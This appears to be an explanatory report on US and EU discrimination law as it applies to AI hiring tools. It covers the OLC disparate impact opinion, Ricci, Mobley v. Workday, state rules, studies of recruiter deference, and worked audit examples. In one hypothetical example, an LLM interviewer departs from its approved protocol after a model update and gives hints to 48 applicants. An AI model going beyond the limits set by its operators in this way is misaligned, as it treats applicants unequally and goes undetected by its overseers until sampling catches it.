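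The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to pressure private employers to do so. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for unequal hiring results creates such pressure. In its view, almost any hiring practice favors some group, so an employer that could be sued over unequal results has an incentive to change them, and the easiest way is to make decisions with race in mind.

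Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who would have been promoted, because it lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit.

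To remove this pressure, the opinion interprets each step of a disparate impact case in the employer's favor. Statistical gaps would matter only as evidence that the employer probably intended to discriminate.

| Step | What the statute requires | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The applicants' case | Show that a particular practice causes the disparity | Show that the practice itself, and not outside factors, causes it, with supporting facts from the start of the lawsuit |
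| The employer's defense | Prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose |
| The alternative | Show that the employer refuses a less discriminatory alternative | Prove that the alternative works equally well and costs no more |

The difference would probably decide the warehouse case. Under the opinion's reading, the employer could defend its AI interview by pointing out that reliability and attention to detail matter in a warehouse. It wouldn't need a validation study, even if transcription errors had lowered some scores. The applicants could propose that a person listen to every rejected interview, but that alternative would fail because it costs more.

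The opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs* because it lists high school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume are job-related, and the Supreme Court struck down such a requirement in *Griggs*. In response, the opinion argues that Duke Power probably did intend to discriminate, since its jobs were segregated and it introduced a test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court decided the case on the basis that the company had no discriminatory intent, and held that the consequences of a practice matter as well as its motive.

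In a 2026 explainer on the opinion, the National Women's Law Center defends the existing law. A statistical gap alone doesn't make an employer liable, because the employer can keep any practice it can justify unless a fairer one would also work. Removing an unjustified barrier also helps people in every group. For example, if an employer stops rejecting applicants for a late student loan payment, white applicants with poor credit benefit too.

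The Center also objects that the opinion relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court ruling about voting rights, and on *Wards Cove*, a 1989 employment ruling that Congress partly overrode in 1991. The opinion acknowledges the override but argues that it kept the requirement to prove causation.

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it issued its AI guidance, thinks disparate impact theory matters more as employers adopt AI. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't adequately explain. There may be no human motive to find in such cases, but a rule based on whether the tool measures what the job requires can still be applied.

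Both sides can cite *Ricci*. Defenders can point out that the city lost, so the law already forbids throwing out a fair test to improve the racial balance. The Office of Legal Counsel can reply that fear of a lawsuit led the city to throw out its test anyway. Its opinion includes no estimate of how many employers respond this way, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The objection also applies more to some responses than to others. Replacing a speech recognizer that mishears Black applicants would make the warehouse employer's scores more accurate without making anyone's result depend on race. The opinion warns against responses such as rewriting the rating scale repeatedly until the results by race look right.

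HireVue's method of penalizing group differences while training a scoring model falls between the two. The finished model doesn't require data on an applicant's race, but the company took race into account when building it. Under the opinion, even race-neutral measures are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance, so a vendor that uses this method could be challenged from either direction.

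The Supreme Court could still adopt the administration's view. In *Ricci*, it left open whether disparate impact law is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and Justice Scalia predicted that it would have to decide sooner or later. Even if the Court adopted that view, some claims might survive. The opinion doesn't address age discrimination, because the Constitution treats distinctions by age much less strictly than distinctions by race.

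In the meantime, the opinion can complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for adverse impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Stopping would be a mistake for most employers, because calculating an impact ratio doesn't change anyone's score, and an employer that doesn't calculate it may not learn of a problem until an applicant's lawyer raises it.

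### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important American lawsuit over AI hiring tools, Mobley v. Workday, concerns screening software, not an AI interviewer. Workday sells human resources software that, among other things, rates how well an applicant's skills match a job. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleges that companies using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 positions. He sued for discrimination based on race, age and disability, and later amendments added claims of sex discrimination and violations of California law.

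Workday argued that it couldn't be liable because it was not the applicants' employer, but federal discrimination law also covers an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday a task they traditionally do themselves, which is deciding which applicants to reject. The law firm Maynard Nexsen explains that such an agent counts as an "employer" under all three federal statutes in the case.

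The same theory could apply to the vendor of an AI interviewer. A product that scores applicants or ends interviews on its own does work that recruiters used to do. A vendor that only supplies recordings and transcripts has a better argument that it isn't making employment decisions. The employer remains responsible for its own hiring in either case.

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 24, 2020. Workday objected that this might include "hundreds of millions" of people. The court replied that, if so, it was because the company was plausibly accused of discriminating against a broad swath of applicants. The ruling is preliminary, and Workday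 can ask the court to reverse it once both sides have gathered evidence. By April 2026, thousands of people had joined, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026).

Several rulings followed in 2026:

- **March 6:** The judge held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute. HR Dive reports that she found the EEOC's longstanding interpretation persuasive, even though courts no longer have to defer to agencies.
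- **May 29:** A magistrate judge ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its bias-testing data or its customers' applicant data.
- **June 22:** Judge Lin let the California claims proceed, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.
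- **July 6:** She refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately.

The June ruling matters most to vendors. Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so applicants don't first have to show that Workday's customers are liable. The law can also protect applicants who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.

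The May ruling could make the case hard to prove. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* reports that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests because its attorneys had selected the data and the purpose was legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by publicly mentioning that the tests existed. It also didn't have legal control over its customers' applicant data, so the plaintiffs have to get that data from the employers, some of which had already told them to ask Workday.

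An employer can't count on keeping every audit confidential. New York City requires employers to publish some bias audits, and an employer that uses favorable test results in its defense will probably have to disclose the rest.

The plaintiffs' lawyers have also made their task harder. In a January 2026 order, the same court described strong evidence that they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had not subpoenaed any of Workday's customers, although they had received a customer list in October.

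The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The latest ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* is the July denial of an early appeal, and Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the two sides were still gathering evidence. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday denies discrimination and told Reuters that its technology looks only at job qualifications.

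### Lawsuits over AI interviews

The few lawsuits about AI interviews have mostly concerned privacy and consent. In *Baker v. CVS Health*, an applicant alleged that CVS had judged applicants' honesty using HireVue video interviews and software that analyzed their facial expressions. Massachusetts restricts lie detectors in hiring and requires employers to tell applicants about the restriction. In February 2024, a federal judge let the applicant proceed with the claim that CVS had not given this notice.

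In the same month, a federal judge refused to dismiss most of *Deyerler v. HireVue*, in which applicants alleged that the company had collected measurements of their faces without the consent that Illinois's biometric privacy law requires. HireVue had announced in 2021 that it was dropping facial analysis. The Illinois law also covers voiceprints, so a vendor that identifies applicants by voice needs consent too, though transcribing speech may not create a voiceprint.

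According to HR Dive, applicants suing Eightfold allege that the company collected information about them from unverified sources, without their knowledge or consent, and ranked them by "likelihood of success". The claims concern the resulting reports on applicants, not Eightfold's AI Interviewer.

The complaint against Intuit and HireVue is closer to a discrimination case about an AI interview, but the companies dispute that AI scored the interview. No court appears to have decided whether a conversational AI interviewer has an unlawful disparate impact.

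### Rules in California, Illinois, Colorado and the EU

Since October 1, 2025, California regulations have explicitly applied the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools. Under the regulations, software that analyzes an applicant's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate, and a vendor that screens applicants for an employer is the employer's agent. The regulations don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool, how well and how recently it did so, and how it responded to the results. An employer that found a low adverse impact ratio and did nothing could be worse off than if it hadn't tested.

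From January 1, 2027, California's separate privacy rules will require larger businesses whose tools replace or substantially replace human judgment to notify applicants beforehand and usually let them opt out. Businesses don't have to offer the opt-out if applicants can appeal to a person with authority to change the decision. Some hiring tools that work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate are also exempt from the opt-out.

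Illinois has two relevant laws. Since January 1, 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and required them to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. An older law covers AI analysis of recorded video interviews. The employer has to explain how the AI works, get the applicant's consent, and delete the video within 30 days if the applicant asks. This law wouldn't cover an interview by phone.

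Colorado's rules have changed the most. A 2024 law required employers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems and to assess the systems' effects every year. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. They then appear to have replaced it in May with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027, and drops both duties.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. Most duties for these systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work from a person's face or voice, and the European Commission interprets this ban as covering recruitment. Because the Colorado and EU dates have already changed, employers should confirm them in the official texts.

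| | Testing | Notice to applicants | Human review | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not required, but counts as evidence | Before use, from 2027, if the tool replaces human judgment | An appeal is one way to avoid offering an opt-out, from 2027 | Four years |
| Illinois | Not required | Whenever the employer uses AI in hiring, plus consent for AI-analyzed video | Not required | Videos deleted on request; race data reported if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview |
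| Colorado (replacement law) | No annual assessment | Before use and after a rejection | On request after a rejection, where commercially reasonable | Three years |
| EU (high-risk duties) | The vendor must test the system and check its data for bias | Before or during use | Trained staff must oversee the system and be able to override it | The employer keeps logs for at least six months |

None of these laws sets a minimum impact ratio. EU law places most of the technical work on the vendor, while the American laws put most duties on the employer, which may not have the vendor's data. An employer's contract with the vendor should therefore guarantee access to the recordings, scores and model versions needed for an audit or a lawsuit.

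The rules on records can also conflict. Federal regulations generally require employers to keep hiring records for at least a year, and longer if someone files a discrimination charge. In Illinois, though, an applicant can ask an employer to delete a video interview, and the employer then has 30 days to do so. An employer that receives such a request should get legal advice before it erases the only recording that could show what the interviewer asked.

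## Human review and correcting a failing interviewer

Several of these laws rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. But "human review" can mean three different jobs, and an employer that has filled one may believe it has filled all three.

| Job | What the person looks at | What the person can catch | What the person will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing each recommendation | One applicant's answers and score | A misheard answer, or a score that the answers don't support | A gap between groups, which no single interview reveals |
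| Reviewing a sample | A random set of interviews | Hints, skipped questions, forbidden topics | Rare problems that fall outside the sample |
| Deciding whether the system stays in use | Sample results, impact ratios, complaints | A pattern that calls for a stop or a redesign | Anything nobody measured |

Whoever decides whether the system stays in use needs the authority to switch it off without the vendor's agreement.

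Reviewers of individual recommendations often see only the applicants the software recommended. Fortune (2026) notes that a recommendation from pymetrics only put an applicant into the pool that people reviewed. Such reviewers can turn down someone the software wrongly advanced, but they can't rescue anyone it wrongly rejected. In the warehouse example, nobody would listen to the interview of the applicant whose "didn't" became "did".

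### Do reviewers correct biased recommendations?

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 Americans recruited online to choose applicants for interviews. For each job, participants had four minutes to pick three of five résumés. Two belonged to white men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four men were about equally qualified. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified, so participants had to favor one group or the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

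| AI recommendations | Share favoring white applicants | Estimated chance that a participant favored white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Only white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| No white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no clear racial preference when they chose without the AI, but when they saw its recommendations, they copied its preference almost exactly. In some conditions, even people who thought the recommendations were poor shifted their choices toward them.

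The 90% figure probably overstates how far a recruiter would follow a bad recommendation. The four qualified applicants were so similar that participants had little besides the AI's recommendations to help them choose, and anyone who picked both recommended applicants automatically favored the AI's group. The participants were also not professional recruiters, although those with hiring experience did no better.

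Professionals in a European experiment followed AI less closely, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. Some used an AI that ignored sex and nationality. Others used one that favored men and Germans, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

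The professionals followed both AIs equally often. They chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the AI's grades differed by two levels. That was still enough to change which gender they favored. Professionals without AI favored women, those with the biased AI favored men, and those with the fairer AI favored neither.

A Danish study is more encouraging about human review. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analyzed how recruiters at the job portal Jobindex, where Kaya works, filled candidate lists for 58,765 jobs. They divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. In the 37,070 jobs where recruiters looked at the AI's suggestions, this ratio would have been 0.71 if they had contacted only the AI's top picks. It was 0.79 among the suggested candidates they did contact, and 0.85 when candidates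 they found themselves were included.

The recruiters decided when to use the AI, so the jobs with and without it may have differed in other ways. They couldn't see candidates' names or sex. The ratios don't account for occupation or qualifications, so a higher ratio doesn't prove that the recruiters chose more accurately. But the recruiters could search beyond the AI's list, which someone who only approves or rejects recommendations cannot do.

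A simple calculation shows how much deference matters. Suppose the AI would advance 30% of women and 40% of men, while recruiters judging independently would advance 36% of each. If recruiters accept the AI's decision for a random share *d* of applicants and judge the rest themselves, each group's final rate is

final rate = d × AI's rate + (1 − d) × recruiters' rate

If *d* is 90%, the rates are 30.6% and 39.6%, and review raises the impact ratio only from 0.75 to 0.77. If *d* is 50%, the ratio is 0.87. An employer can estimate *d* by having recruiters judge some interviews without seeing the score.

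### What improves a reviewer's judgment

More accurate AI can make reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, explains this with a model in which recruiters check an applicant only if the risk that the AI is wrong outweighs the effort of checking. Suppose checking always reveals the truth, but a recruiter checks only if the risk of error is above 20%. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the recruiter checks everyone and makes no mistakes. If the AI improves to 85%, the recruiter checks no one and is wrong 15% of the time.

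Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 résumés. Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI spent less time on each résumé than those with the 75%-accurate one, and their judgments scored worse on a scale that combined correctness with confidence. The difference in correctness alone could have been due to chance. Both groups did better on average than recruiters without AI, so the result supports keeping reviewers alert rather than buying a less accurate product.

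An employer can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting interviews with known errors. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50, review misses about 30% of errors of that kind. Reviewers could also record their own rating before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. These experiments don't directly support either method, but both methods address the problem seen in them.

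Training has weaker evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing applicants. They chose applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

The professionals in the European experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether decisions turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. An override rule for the warehouse might let a recruiter change a score if the recording contradicts the transcript or the answer fits a different point on the anchored scale, but not because the applicant "seemed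 unsure".

Reviewers need reasonable workloads too. Avery and colleagues found that recruiters' interview scores, and how well those scores predicted later careers, varied with the time of day. The recruiters also bunched their ratings together, which made the ratings less useful for telling applicants apart. TechDispatch (2025), a European data protection briefing, warns against assuming that overseers know what to do, can do it and have the right intentions.

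### When the interviewer gives hints

Suppose the warehouse employer reviews 30 interviews a week and finds that the AI interviewer gave hints in two of them. In one, an applicant asked for help with the question about a mistaken order, and the interviewer replied, "For example, did you tell your shift lead?" The log shows that the vendor switched to a new model ten days earlier, and the system has interviewed 1,200 people since.

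The employer has to decide at once whether to stop the system or restrict it. The LLM wrote the hints itself, so the employer can limit it to approved sentences and keep interviewing. If the product has no such setting, recruiters should take over by phone with the same protocol. If the LLM had asked about an applicant's disability, that would justify stopping it immediately. Whether it stops or restricts the system, the employer should hold all undecided applications from the 1,200 interviews.

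Next, it needs to find out who received hints. An applicant usually has to ask for one, so reviewers start with the 120 interviews in which someone asked for help, and find hints in 48. They then check a random 300 of the other 1,080 interviews and find none, so probably no more than about 11 of those 1,080 contain hints.

The interviewer gave hints to 48 applicants, 36 men and 12 women, although it had interviewed 600 of each. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. But 90 men and 30 women had asked for help, so the interviewer gave hints to 40% of those who asked in each group. It seems to have treated men's and women's requests alike, and men benefited more because more of them asked.

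The employer should offer the 48 applicants a new interview on that competency. It can't deduct points instead, because nobody knows how they would have answered without help. The new interview should use a different question of similar difficulty, since the applicants now know what the old one rewards. If someone declines, the employer can average their scores on the other five questions. Applicants who already have job offers should keep them, because the mistake was the employer's.

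Whether the hints harmed other applicants depends on how the employer selects. They lost nothing directly if everyone above a pass mark advances, but if only the top 100 advance, an applicant who got in because of a hint took someone else's place. The employer should rank everyone again with the corrected scores and add places for the people who should have advanced.

To find the cause, the vendor can replay the requests for help to the old and new models. If only the new one gives hints, the update probably caused the problem. Restoring the old model may fix it quickly, but a controller that always answers such requests with "I can't suggest an answer" is safer, because the next update can't change the wording.

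Testers then send the repaired system 300 simulated requests for help, phrased in many ways. If none of the replies contains a hint, the system probably gives hints in response to fewer than 1% of such requests. About one applicant in ten asks for help, so hints would occur in fewer than 0.1% of interviews. Real applicants will think of requests that the testers didn't, so the employer resumes normal use with the system limited to approved sentences and reviews 100 interviews a week for the first month.

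### When the protocol itself produces the gap

Suppose the interviewer follows its protocol perfectly but advances 60 of 200 women (30%) and 100 of 250 men (40%), an impact ratio of 0.75. Closer control of the LLM's wording won't reduce this gap. The employer starts by comparing women's and men's average scores on each question, which is scored from 1 to 5.

| Competency | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
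| Reliability | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Attention to detail | 3.4 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| Safe work around forklifts | 3.7 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Teamwork | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Learning new equipment | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Keeping pace | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 20.9 | 19.8 | 1.1 |

Most of the gap between men's and women's scores comes from one question, "Tell me about a time you worked safely around forklifts." The speech recognizer or the scoring model could still be the cause, so trained raters score corrected transcripts of the same answers without knowing who gave them. They find nearly the same gap, which suggests the question is responsible. More of the men have had warehouse jobs, and applicants who have never been near a forklift get a 1.

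This employer trains all its new order pickers to work around forklifts in their first week. The Uniform Guidelines don't accept content evidence for skills that workers learn after being hired, so the question is hard to defend. If new hires had to drive a forklift from their first day, the employer might have good grounds to keep the question, even with a ratio of 0.75.

The Guidelines also expect an employer that validates a procedure to look for alternatives. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. National Law Review's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence Systems for Bias in Employment Decision-Making* (2025) lists common remedies, including changing cut-offs, replacing or removing a tool's inputs, and changing when or how people use the tool.

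Here the employer could drop the forklift question or replace it with a situational one: "You are carrying a box and a forklift starts backing toward you. What do you do?" The vendor tries each version on 400 current order pickers from several clients, whose supervisors have already rated their work. The employer also adds the new question to its next 450 interviews without counting it yet. The results might look like this, with the same number of applicants advancing each time:

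| Version | Correlation with supervisors' ratings | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| No forklift question | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Situational question | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The situational question is the best choice, because it predicts performance about as well as the original and removes most of the gap. The two versions share five questions, so their total scores will correlate highly, perhaps at 0.9. At that correlation, 400 employees are enough to measure the difference in validity to within about 0.04. The impact ratio is much less certain. With 450 applicants, the 95% interval around 0.90 runs from about 0.70 to 1.16, so the employer has to calculate it again after the next campaign.

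If an employer tries twenty rewrites of a question and keeps the one with the best impact ratio, that ratio may be due to chance. The employer should write down a job-related reason for each version before seeing the results, then check the chosen version on new applicants. If no alternative predicts job performance as well and the original question is valid for the job, the employer can keep the original and preserve the evidence for that decision.

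### What the employer may not do to close the gap

It is illegal to add 1.1 points to every woman's score or give women a lower pass mark, though these would be the quickest fixes. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It makes no exception for employers trying to repair adverse impact. A scored AI interview probably counts as an employment test.

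Discarding the results is risky too. New Haven lost *Ricci v. DeStefano* after discarding the results of a fire captain exam that Black and Hispanic candidates had passed at 0.59 times the white rate. To justify discarding them, the city also needed strong evidence that the exam wasn't job-related or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less adverse impact.

The warehouse employer has better evidence than New Haven had, because it has found a specific question that it can't defend. But if it rescored the 450 applicants without that question and advanced the same number of people, some men who had passed would lose their places, and they could argue that their sex was the reason. It is safer to let everyone who passed go forward and start using the new question in the next campaign. The employer should get legal advice before reopening the old results.

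The remedy for the hints doesn't raise the same problem. The employer gives those applicants a new question because their interviews went wrong, and would do so whichever sex the hints had helped.

Employers have more freedom to change an interview before anyone takes it, because no applicant has a result to lose yet. The Supreme Court said in *Ricci* that employers designing a test may consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. An employer can therefore try out questions, drop those with unexplained score gaps between groups and choose a better speech recognizer, as long as it then applies the same questions, scale and cut-off to everyone.

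The law is less clear on whether a vendor may use applicants' race or sex to train a fairer scoring model, as HireVue did. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) states that any method that relies on protected characteristics in training conflicts with discrimination law, but this summary of the law comes from a computer science paper and goes further than *Ricci*.

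### Which changes call for new tests

An employer doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. It should repeat the ones whose results the change could affect.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | New hints, different labels for incomplete answers, different scores | Saved difficult conversations, human-rated answers, paired tests |
| Prompt (the LLM's written instructions) | The same problems, even after a small edit | The same tests, for whichever part uses the prompt |
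| Voice | Mispronunciations, a faster pace, more people dropping out | Timing, applicants' understanding, completion rates by group |
| Questions, probes or rating scale | Weaker job-relatedness, new adverse impact | Link to the job analysis, validity, impact ratios |
| Applicant pool | Unfamiliar accents, less experience, different answers | Transcription errors, completion rates, impact ratios |

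When the employer adopts a new speech recognizer, it should run the same transcription tests as it would for a new applicant pool. It should also start a new monitoring sample after any of these changes.

Results can change even when nobody deliberately changes the system. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining of the software. The process may not have become fairer, because both rates also fell by about half. Either way, an audit from 2017 would have been a poor guide to results in 2022. Employers should therefore recalculate impact ratios on a schedule, and sooner if completion rates or average scores change.

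### Records and who keeps them

The Barcelona audit also shows how missing records can keep an auditor from finding the cause of a disparity. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so the overall result looked balanced. But the agency shortlisted women at 0.79 times the men's rate for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 times for full-time jobs. Its analysts chose the search terms and built the shortlists, but didn't record the terms or their reasons for leaving people out. The software vendor didn't disclose how its matching worked. Galdón-Clavell therefore couldn't tell whether the software, the analysts or differences among the candidates had caused the gaps.

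An employer with an AI interviewer needs records that let it distinguish these causes. It should keep the full interview log, the AI's original score, the reviewer's own rating, the final decision and the reason for following or overriding the AI. With only the final decision, it can't calculate whether reviewers narrow or widen the gap. For each remedy, it should record what went wrong, whom it contacted, which alternatives it considered, how valid each was and who made the decision.

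The National Law Review article, by lawyers at Ogletree Deakins, recommends having lawyers direct the audits so that the analysis stays privileged. Privilege may protect discussion of a problem, but an employer will still need ordinary records of the interviews and decisions to defend itself.

The work divides roughly as follows.

| Task | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Gives notice, keeps the old version available and supplies its test results | Decides when to switch and tests its own protocol |
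| Protocol | Provides settings that enforce it | Writes it from the job analysis and approves every change |
| Interview records | Stores and exports recordings, logs, scores and version numbers | Sets how long to keep them and controls access |
| Validity and adverse impact | Supports studies across clients | Tests its own jobs, cut-offs and applicants |
| Failures | Reports faults found at other clients and repairs the software | Stops or restricts use, contacts applicants and offers new interviews |

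The employer needs these duties in the contract, along with the right to audit the system. Notice of updates is especially important. In the hint example, the vendor changed the model, the employer didn't test the change, and the system interviewed 1,200 people before anyone acted.
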